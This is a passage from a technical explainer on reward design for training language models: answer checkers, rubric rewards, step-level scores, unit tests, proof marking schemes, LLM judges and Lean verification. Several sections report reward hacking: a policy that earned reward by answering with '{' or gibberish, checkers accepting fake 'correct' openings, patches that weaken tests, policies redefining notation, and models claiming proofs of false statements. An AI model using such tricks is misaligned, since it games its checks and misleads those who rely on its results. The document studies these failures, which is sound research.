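In a further experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three checkers. Before training, the model averaged 13.31 on their benchmarks.

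| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR (mostly numerical answers) | Trained on the Principia Collection (complex answers) |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model tuned for checking | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker makes little difference for numerical answers, but for complex ones it determines whether training works. general-verifier's verdicts matched people's on 82.74% of VerifyBench, yet training with it made the policy worse. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched on 95.24%, but it had an advantage because the reference answers in the Principia Collection came from a majority vote among eight of its own attempts. Still, the policy trained with it improved from 12.5% to 22.7% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition whose answers are independent of GPT-OSS-120B.

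A checker that does well on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training. Huang and colleagues tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter checker on labelled verdicts, which raised its recall on the difficult cases from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training iterations with this checker, the reward jumped, but the policy's accuracy as judged by GPT-4o did not improve and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker marked as correct. The best saved version of the policy scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% reached with the program alone.

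They also tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of fake answer. The tuned checker accepted openings that assert the answer is correct 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before tuning. Larger checkers tended to accept fewer fakes, but not reliably. The general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted at most 1.3% of the fakes in any of six main categories, while its mathematics version accepted 37.8% in one of them.

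The most robust option was xVerify, a checker that outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Its three-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% in those six categories, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend rules where they work, a hybrid where rules miss too many correct answers, and a verdict-only model if the system needs a model. A developer can make all these repairs without a rubric.

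### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose someone solving the heating problem misreads both the mass and the power as half their real values. The calculation becomes 1 × 4,186 × 80 / 1,000, which is still 335 s, so even a perfect answer checker gives the solution full reward.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions of this kind. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on final answers alone and collected 680 of its solutions, four for each of 170 problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning led to a right answer. Four doctoral students then reviewed the solutions and settled on six types.

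| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that it isn't zero; *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the right value after several confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
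| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these are slips that a teacher might overlook, but others invalidate the whole argument. In one problem, a process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model counted each of the three moves as a whole application, so it undid two applications instead of six. Its answer was still correct, because two applications return every point to its starting place and undoing any even number therefore gives the same result.

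To find out where the right value in a Miracle Step comes from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Random guessing can't explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other five types.

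Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised many of these answers during pretraining, but they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. It is also thin, because if the comparison used the 21 Miracle Steps solutions in the table, the 20-point gap amounts to about four solutions.

Larger models also reached some correct answers through flawed reasoning. The team tested four leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only in this way. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers and o4-mini's in 12 of 25, though some of o4-mini's solutions were so terse that annotators found them hard to assess.

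### Grading the reasoning

Before rubrics, developers used process reward models to reward sound reasoning. These models score each step of a solution and are trained on solutions in which people or an automatic procedure have marked the good and bad steps. Chen and colleagues treat this as the process-level counterpart of grading the final output. But labelling steps is expensive, and a score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

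A rubric makes the grading standard explicit, but it can still be too general. The judge in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) rates any mathematical solution from 0 to 10 on understanding, strategy, coherence and support for the answer. A right answer with an invalid derivation can score low, but the scales don't specify what a particular problem requires.

Mang and colleagues use a separate rubric for each problem, which they build into a Rubric Reward Model in three phases:

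1. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a ten-point rubric that must accept any valid method. In their model example, a proof that four points form a square, 1 point is for stating a strategy, 6 are for establishing the necessary properties and 3 are for drawing the conclusion. Four equal sides alone don't earn all 6, because the shape could be a rhombus. The team discards problems on which Gemini's own answer disagrees with the reference.
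2. Gemini uses these rubrics to score solutions of varied quality from 0 to 10.
3. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to reproduce the scores. It first imitates examples, then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}$$

so a prediction of 6 where Gemini gave 8 earns 0.8.

The finished model detected flawed solutions with an F1 score of 0.693. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. An ordinary Qwen3-4B given only descriptions of the six flaws scored 0.549, and an existing process reward model scored 0.381. The new model had an advantage over the ordinary Qwen3-4B because it had trained on Gemini's scores. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

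The team then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems. One copy's only reward was the rubric score, while the other received 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that passes Gemini's check. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the answer-trained model scored 26.7% (about 8 problems) and the rubric-trained model 62.6% (about 19). Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

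Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training data and verified the results, so the policy might have learned only to produce what Gemini accepts. To test this, Mang and colleagues had people label solutions from both models, and Gemini's verdicts matched the human labels on 88.1% of them. The paper reports an F1 of 0.90 for recognising sound solutions. People found nothing wrong with 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini marked as flawed, so its F1 for finding flaws works out at about 0.85.

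Gemini graded strictly and did not favour the rubric-trained model. It passed 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the answer-trained model and 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model.

The improvement also looks smaller in the human labels than in the main results. People found flaws in 152 of 403 right-answer solutions from the answer-trained model (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). This is compatible with a large rise in Pass@1024, which needs only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and can rise a lot while the typical solution improves slightly. The 71% drop may also be too high, because the count leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. The rubric-trained model was trained to earn perfect scores, so a larger share of its remaining flaws is probably in that group than for the answer-trained model.

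Even if the improvement is real, it may come mostly from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics rather than from the rubric format. Mang and colleagues admit that they can't separate the two. They say having Gemini grade every step directly, without rubrics, would take about 200 calls per problem. A control that needs fewer calls would be to have Gemini score the phase-two solutions without a rubric and train a second small model on those scores.

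### What unit tests miss in code

In programming, the answer checker is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A patch (a change to the code) can pass these tests and still leave the cause of a bug in place, fail on an untested input, or alter unrelated files.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that cover such faults. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project's code so that its criteria can refer to the functions and conventions there. It then lists weighted yes-or-no criteria under four headings: whether the edits are minimal and in the right place, whether they meet the request, whether they avoid cheating such as weakening the tests, and whether the code should run as intended. GPT-5 grades each patch against the list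 without running the code.

They tested the method on 500 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder wrote 16 patches for each issue, and each method picked one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 49.0% |
| By a judge with no rubric | 50.2% |
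| By the agent's rubric | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 65.6% |

The rubric is thus the best substitute here when good tests are missing. It is less certain that it improves on good tests. For patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It rated the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. No human checked these ratings, and GPT-5 had also graded the patches. Subtracting reward for every objection would penalise many working patches for no good reason.

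### Combining the two rewards

When a reference answer and a rubric are both available, the reward can use both. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) takes a weighted sum:

$$R = \lambda\,R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where λ is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. *LongTraceRL* (2026), a method for questions about long documents, makes rubric credit conditional on a right final answer, which is a form of gate. Its rubric checks whether the response mentions the people, places and things that link the evidence together. Without the condition, a policy could earn credit by listing every name in the documents.

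The table applies these ideas to four invented solutions. Both mixtures give the answer and the rubric equal weight.

| Solution | Answer only | Rubric only | Mixture | Mixture, rubric credit only for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right answer by coincidence | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answer after one late slip | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
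| Wrong answer, nothing useful | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

With the rubric alone, a near miss scores higher than a lucky right answer, which may be what a teacher wants. Both mixtures score the right answer higher, but if λ were 0.9, the near miss would again score higher, 0.72 to 0.37.

All four columns give one score to a whole solution, so its good and bad steps get the same reward. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that score is wrong for individual steps. They had a judge model mark the steps in about 1,000 solutions. It marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9% as right in solutions with a wrong answer.

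Their method has a judge attach each criterion to the step it concerns. Expected moves and optional extras add to the step's score, and known errors subtract from it. The method compares that score with the scores for the same step in other attempts at the problem. It adds the result to the usual comparison of final answers:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \bar d_{i,k}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of solution *i* for its final answer (with a small part for format), *μ* and *σ* are the average and spread across the attempts, and *d̄<sub>i,k</sub>* is the relative rubric score of step *k*. As in GRPO, a positive *A* makes the text more likely and a negative *A* makes it less likely. A bad step in a successful solution is therefore reinforced less than the steps around it, or even penalised.

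The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models of two sizes.

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Final answer only | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric score per solution | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Final answer plus rubric scores per step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Compared with rewarding only the final answer, a single rubric score raised the two models' averages by only 1.7 and 0.8 points, while combining step-by-step scores with the final answer raised them by 5.3 and 3.5. Keeping the two parts of the formula separate mattered less, since merging them lowered the smaller model's average only to 72.06. The training algorithm had a larger effect than any rubric. The final-answer baseline used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and plain GRPO with a final-answer reward reached only 58.54 and 61.65.

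Evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the number of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong step rose from 10 of 29 with one rubric score to 14 of 30 with step-by-step scores, as judged by a language model.

Other comparisons from 2026 are mixed. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trained a model on questions about images. Adding rubric credit to the answer reward raised scores on general and knowledge questions by an average of 1.79 points. On visual reasoning, the mixture was only slightly ahead, and the answer reward alone did better on some of the tests. *SARL* (2026) combined final-answer rewards with a score for the structure of the reasoning, rather than a rubric. The combination came first with one training algorithm and last with another, but the differences were about a point or less and the runs weren't repeated. Differences that small could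 be noise, including in the rubric studies.

When only the result matters, a checker alone is therefore the best-supported choice for short numerical answers. Even replacing rule-based checking with a large model gained less than two points on DeepScaleR. For long solutions whose reasoning people will read or build on, combining a checker with a rubric has the best support, as long as the final answer carries enough weight that a correct solution scores higher than a persuasive wrong one.

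The case for dropping the answer check altogether is weaker. Besides the Miracle Steps study, *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) found that training with a judge that used a rubric of common errors produced a better mathematics model than training with a final-answer reward. In code, the same judge beat a judge without a rubric, but the paper does not report an advantage over running the tests.

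## How is partial credit given for proofs and derivations?

A proof has no final number for an answer checker to compare, and most attempts at a hard proof are incomplete but have some merit. Mathematics competitions therefore write a marking scheme for each problem, which is a rubric that assigns points to the steps of a solution and lists the errors that reduce or cap the score. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and several similar contests, graders score each solution from 0 to 7. A developer can give such a scheme to a judge and use the score as a reward, provided the judge can distinguish steps the policy has proved from steps it has only asserted.

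### A marking scheme for one Olympiad problem

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and *P*(0) ≠ 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every real polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that *P* has a nonreal root.

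The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

1. Keep any *k* + 1 of the roots and discard the others. Every divisor of the smaller polynomial also divides *P*, so it is enough to treat the case *n* = *k* + 1.
2. Write *P* as (*x* + *r*<sub>1</sub>)…(*x* + *r<sub>n</sub>*) and leave out one factor at a time. This gives *n* polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves *n* − 2 positions, so two of the polynomials have a zero in the same position.
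3. Suppose those two are the ones without *r*<sub>1</sub> and without *r*<sub>2</sub>, and the shared zero is the coefficient of *x<sup>m</sup>*. Let *Q* be the product of the remaining factors, with coefficients *b*. Then

$$r_2 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0$$

Since *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> differ, subtracting one equation from the other gives *b<sub>m</sub>* = 0, and then *b*<sub>*m*−1</sub> = 0 as well.

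4. Prove a lemma: a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots. By Rolle's theorem, if the roots of *Q* are real and distinct, so are those of its derivatives. But differentiating *m* − 1 times leaves a polynomial with no constant or linear term, which has a double root at 0.

The marking scheme follows these steps:

| Part of the scheme | Rules |
|---|---|
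| Checkpoints, added together | 1 point for step 1 (or for a complete proof when *k* = 1); 2 for step 2; 2 for step 3; 2 for step 4, or 1 if the lemma is only partly proved |
| Caps | At most 6 if step 1 has no justification, 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, 3 if the solution stops after step 2 |
| Deduction | 1 point for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> differ |
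| No credit | Assuming without reason that a special case is enough; merely stating a theorem; working through examples; noting that the roots are not zero |

The last row gives no credit for material that a presence criterion would reward. A solution that names Rolle's theorem and tries three examples earns nothing, even though it contains plenty of relevant mathematics.

Suppose a solver completes the first two steps, writes down both equations in step 3 and concludes that the two coefficients are zero, without mentioning that *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> differ. For the lemma, the solver correctly applies Rolle's theorem to the derivatives and differentiates until the constant term disappears. The solver then wrongly claims that a root at 0 contradicts *Q*(0) ≠ 0. A derivative can be zero where the original polynomial isn't. For example, *x*² − 1 is −1 at 0, but its derivative 2*x*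 is 0 there.

The first three steps earn 5 points, and the gap in step 3 costs 1. If the lemma earns nothing, the total is 4. A grader who gives 1 point for the correct use of Rolle's theorem has 6 points before the deduction and the cap. Deducting first and then capping at 5 gives 5, while capping first gives 4. The printed scheme doesn't specify which comes first, or how to tell a partly proved lemma from a flawed one. Two careful graders can therefore differ by a point, and a developer who wants consistent rewards should settle such questions in the scheme.

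### How well judges follow a scheme

The problem comes from ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' dataset of 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one solution to every problem, 435 in all. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of these schemes reasonable and of high quality.

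Experts with experience of the Putnam competition (a contest for undergraduates) or national Olympiads then graded the solutions. Two of them graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They settled larger differences by discussion. The agreement rate may slightly overstate the human graders' reliability, since they used the same grading schemes and could consult an AI-generated judgment.

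The researchers gave judges different amounts of information and compared the judges' scores with the experts'. The table shows the results for o3. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the expert score, in points out of 7, and a positive bias means that the judge's scores were too high.

| What o3 received besides the solution | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
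| Problem only | 1.680 | +0.924 | 49.5% |
| Problem and reference solution | 1.330 | +0.478 | 65.3% |
| Problem and marking scheme | 1.069 | −0.381 | 72.8% |
| Problem, reference solution and marking scheme | 0.964 | −0.008 | 76.5% |

When o3 had the problem but not the reference and scheme, it had trouble judging how much progress a proof made. It gave poor proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too many on average, and it gave good ones (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points fewer than it did with the reference and scheme. It also gave 1.4 points too many on problems it couldn't solve itself, which matches what Krumdick and colleagues found for finance questions. o3 gave one proof from the 2022 Putnam competition full marks without the reference and scheme, but only 1 point with them, after noticing that a key inequality fails for some values.

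The other five judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the lowest error with the scheme alone, although adding the reference made little difference for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding it raised every judge's average score by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. This lowered the error for o3, which had been too strict, and raised it for the others, most of which were already too generous. The choice of judge mattered more than the context. GPT-4o with a scheme had an error of 1.827, worse than o3 with neither a scheme nor a reference.

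Some of the scheme's benefit comes from giving the judge the same scheme that the human graders used. When o3 was given the reference and a fresh scheme that Gemini wrote from the same prompt, its error rose from 0.964 to 1.156. This removed about half of the improvement over giving o3 the reference alone. Agreement with experts therefore measures both mathematical judgment and whether the judge and the experts divide the seven points in the same way.

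The best configuration, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the reference and scheme and takes the median score. This lowers the error only slightly, to 0.926, and puts 77.7% of scores within one point of the experts'. Having the judge find errors and then assign a score in separate stages helped o4-mini but made o3 worse.

A reward has to rank solutions to the same problem, so the researchers also used ProofGrader to choose among them. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, which human experts graded. The table shows the average expert score of the proofs each method picked.

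| Method of selection | Average expert score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Judge that says only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human experts' own scores | 4.62 |

A binary judge can't rank proofs that receive the same verdict, even when one is almost complete and another has barely begun. This is the best argument for partial credit in training, where GRPO also needs rewards that differ within a group. But choosing among 16 fixed proofs is a weak test of a judge, because no policy is learning from the judge's mistakes. Ma and colleagues had not yet trained a policy with ProofGrader.

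### Four cases that are hard to grade

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The researchers read 50 solutions with large errors, and their examples show why grading still requires judgment even with a detailed scheme.

A proof may use a valid method that the grading scheme doesn't include. Human graders in ProofBench treated the scheme as a guide to the expected solution and gave credit for equivalent progress by another route. Model judges can receive the same instruction, but only the strongest graded more accurately with it. o3's error was 0.964 with the flexible instruction and 1.095 when it had to follow the scheme literally. Gemini's error was lower with the literal instruction (1.231 against 1.342) because it tended to give too much credit when it had discretion.

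Whoever writes the scheme can reduce this problem by describing several routes and telling the grader to count only the one with the highest subtotal. Ma and colleagues included this rule in their prompt for writing schemes. It also prevents a solver from adding up easy points from different routes. Describing several routes doesn't help with those that nobody anticipated. Their experts cited a problem for which the official scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the solver had proved. The model-written schemes gave points only for steps in the official solution, so a solver who proved a weaker bound by another method could get nothing.

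An early mistake can lower a score too much. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, started again and found a valid proof. A human would grade the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the abandoned attempt and gave almost no credit. In another case, a solution lost points twice for the same error, first because later checkpoints depended on it and then through a general deduction for a major error. A grading scheme can prevent both problems by stating that graders should ignore abandoned work and deduct points for each error only once.

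Proofs leave out some trivial steps, so the marking scheme also has to specify how much detail is enough. In a geometry proof from USAMO 2023, o3 mislabelled a point but otherwise used a sound coordinate method. ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the label as unproved. Geometry scores were especially unstable because long chains of dependent claims make it hard to tell a harmless omission from a missing argument.

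The opposite error, giving credit to **a confident but unsupported argument**, is more dangerous in training. ProofGrader gave high scores to solutions that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. One DeepSeek-R1 solution included the claim that a certain function is never negative, although simple examples make it negative, and ProofGrader marked this as a missing justification instead of a fatal error. A Gemini solution contained an elaborate argument but no check of the condition that makes it work. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements between o3 with and without context, and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

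The schemes themselves can encourage this. The experts' most serious complaint about model-written schemes was that many used presence criteria, giving points for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reverse the grading process to test judges, inserting errors into correct proofs to match particular deductions.

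### Derivations with numbers

The early-mistake problem is easier to handle in physics examinations. The International Physics Olympiad's official marking schemes, for example, give points for intermediate results. Many school examiners apply a rule called "error carried forward", under which a solver loses points for a wrong value once and can still earn points for using it correctly later.

The heating problem could be marked out of 10, with 2 points for the formula, 1 for the temperature rise, 3 for the energy, 3 for the time and 1 for units. Suppose a solver subtracts 20 from 100 and gets 70. The energy is then 586,040 J instead of 669,760 J, and the time is 293 s instead of 335 s. If each criterion contains only the correct value, the solver scores 3, from the formula and units. With error carried forward, the solver loses only the point for the temperature rise and scores 9.

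Under this rule, the judge has to recalculate each later step from the solver's previous value rather than compare every value with a fixed target, because the right energy now depends on the solver's own temperature rise. Yu and colleagues' division of labour would suit this, with a program redoing the arithmetic. The scheme also needs an exception for mistakes that make the rest of the problem easier, such as a wrong sign that makes an awkward term cancel.

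A score of 9 out of 10 is fair to a student who understands the physics. If that score were a policy's whole reward, a wrong time would receive nearly as much reward as a right one, so a developer would need to add a gate or combine the score with an answer checker's verdict. ProofBench contains only mathematics problems, so its agreement figures don't measure how well judges handle errors carried forward in physics.

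### Juries and simpler scales

ProofBench tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges appear to be better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests language models on recent mathematics. For the 2025 Putnam competition, the organisers used the same rubrics and graders for the models' solutions as for those of human entrants. For another undergraduate contest, two members of the MathArena team wrote the marking schemes, each graded half the problems, and checked each other's decisions.

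For USAMO 2026, the team used judges and then reviewed the results by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, following the method of Ma and colleagues, but the team had to revise most drafts substantially. Some drafts excluded small variations on valid methods. Even after revision, minor wording problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human graders.

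Gemini then rewrote every proof in a standard format, so that presentation would have less influence on the grades. Three judges graded each rewritten proof and could run code to check calculations. If their scores differed by at most two points, the lowest counted, because the team had found that judges tend to be too generous. The recommended limit is one point, but a bug made it two in this test. If the scores differed by more, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again, and the lowest revised score counted.

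| Author of the proofs | Score after human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The jury's scores were within a percentage point of the reviewed scores, but so were GPT-5.4's alone. The advantage of a jury is that nobody has to know beforehand which judge is best. Gemini gave its own proofs 11 points too many and Claude's 19 too many, so general leniency explains its errors better than favouritism towards its own proofs. All three judges were accurate on GPT-5.4's nearly perfect proofs, but two of them misgraded the weaker proofs, where partial credit matters most.

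The human scores are not fully independent of the jury's, because the reviewers read its explanations. On the two geometry problems, where the solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant error. There were also only six problems.

MathArena has another test in which the judge doesn't need to assess a proof. MathArena changes a result from a recent research paper into a plausible statement that contradicts it, then asks a model to prove the new statement. If the paper is right, any claimed proof must be wrong. A model gets 2 points for objecting or admitting that it has no proof, 1 for quietly changing the statement, and 0 for claiming to prove it as given. There is a further deduction if the changed statement still contradicts the paper. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%, and many others scored below 20%. A judge of proofs will therefore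 see many confident proofs of false statements.

A coarser scale also makes grading easier. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to Olympiad problems graded by human experts. They sort the scores into four roughly equal groups: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). A judge has to decide whether a proof is essentially finished, but not whether it deserves 3 points or 4.

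The coarse scale suits a contest in which a solution usually either works or doesn't. When used as a reward, it leaves a five-point gap between "partial" and "almost", which is where the flawed polynomial proof falls, with a score of 4 or 5. For this reason, Luong and colleagues let their human graders use any whole number from 0 to 7. The four labels serve mainly to reduce noise.

Luong and colleagues also built an automatic grader for proofs by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference solution and grading guidelines. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with human scores but can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. A grader that is consistently too generous can also have a high correlation with human scores. Luong and colleagues relied on human experts for their main results on proofs. Their automatic checker for short answers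 agreed with people on 791 of 800 verdicts.

### Training a policy on graded proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's scores to train a policy, not only to select proofs. It applies the same rubric to every problem. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The policy must still prove any published result it cites.

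The judge receives no reference solution or marking scheme, which was the weakest setup in ProofBench, so the team trained it to compensate. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. During training, the judge's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, provided it used the required format.

A judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if it justified the score with an error that wasn't there. The team therefore used expert grades again to train a second model, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the second model's result. The average quality of the judge's explanations, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

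The policy writes a proof and then grades it. Its reward, if the format is correct, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q$$

where *s* is the judge's score for the proof, *s′* is the policy's own score for it, and *q* is the quality of the policy's explanation. The table assumes that the explanation is perfect whenever the policy grades itself accurately.

| Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
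|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't solve a problem earns more reward by saying so than by claiming its proof is correct. It earns the most by finding and repairing the errors before submitting the proof. But the reward depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, the policy loses reward for pointing the flaw out.

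As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find and expert grading slowed, so the team switched to repeated automatic checking. The judge analyses each new proof many times, and the second model reviews any errors reported. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or a 1 if no analysis finds a genuine error. The team sends unclear cases to experts or drops them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that checks found the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figures.

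Human experts graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results took a large amount of computation. The model starts with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refines the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the official graders gave a later DeepSeek model, using the same procedure, 86% on the 2025 Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

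These results are good evidence that a trained judge can guide a policy towards valid proofs without a separate marking scheme for each problem. They don't show how much partial credit helps, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a judge that gives only 0 or 1. Much of the success may also come from the repeated checking. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* suggests treating a growing difference between automatic and human scores as a possible sign of reward hacking. For its own method, the two sets of scores were consistent.

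### What a formal proof settles

If the policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, no judge has to grade the reasoning. The problem becomes a precise statement in code, and a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the rules, so a persuasive style has no effect. This also simplifies the four cases above. Any valid method passes, abandoned attempts don't matter, and the policy has to fill in any omitted step that the software can't supply.

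The program can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translates the polynomial problem using "has a complex root" instead of "has a root that is not real", the policy can prove the statement in one line and receive full reward, because a standard theorem says that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. Leaving out the condition *P*(0) ≠ 0 makes the statement false, so no correct proof can exist. The polynomial *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) is a counterexample because it has only real roots and all its quadratic divisors have a zero coefficient.

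MathArena guards against such mismatches in ArXivLean, a set of 41 formal problems from recent research papers. GPT-5.4 translates each statement, two models check that the meaning is preserved, and a person reviews it. The team first used Gemini 3.1 Pro but found its translations too poor. After the policy submits a proof, the software restores the original statement, rejects unapproved assumptions, and checks that the policy hasn't redefined familiar notation, which could make the statement easier to prove without changing how it looks.

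Formal proof is also expensive and difficult. GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per answer on the first version of ArXivLean. GPT-5.5, the best model at the time of the paper, proved only 17% of the statements, although it scored 98% for ordinary written proofs at USAMO 2026. ArXivLean's research problems are much harder than USAMO's, so the difference doesn't come from Lean alone.

A formal check also gives no partial credit. If a Lean version of the polynomial proof lacked only the last lemma, Lean would not accept it as a proof of the theorem. A developer could reward the policy for each intermediate lemma that Lean verifies, but would still need a marking scheme to determine which lemmas count as progress and how many points each deserves.

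## How are factual claims in long answers graded?

The claims in a long factual answer depend on one another less than the steps of a proof do, so a biography or a summary of a drug's side effects can contain one false claim while the rest are true. There is also no single final answer that a grader could check instead of the individual claims. Grading therefore measures both coverage, which is the share of the required facts that the answer contains, and precision, which is the share of the answer's claims that are true.

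### Coverage and precision

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was and what she is known for. The rubric lists five required facts, worth 2 points each, and the policy's answer makes ten claims.

| Claim in the answer | Required by the rubric | True |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | yes | yes |
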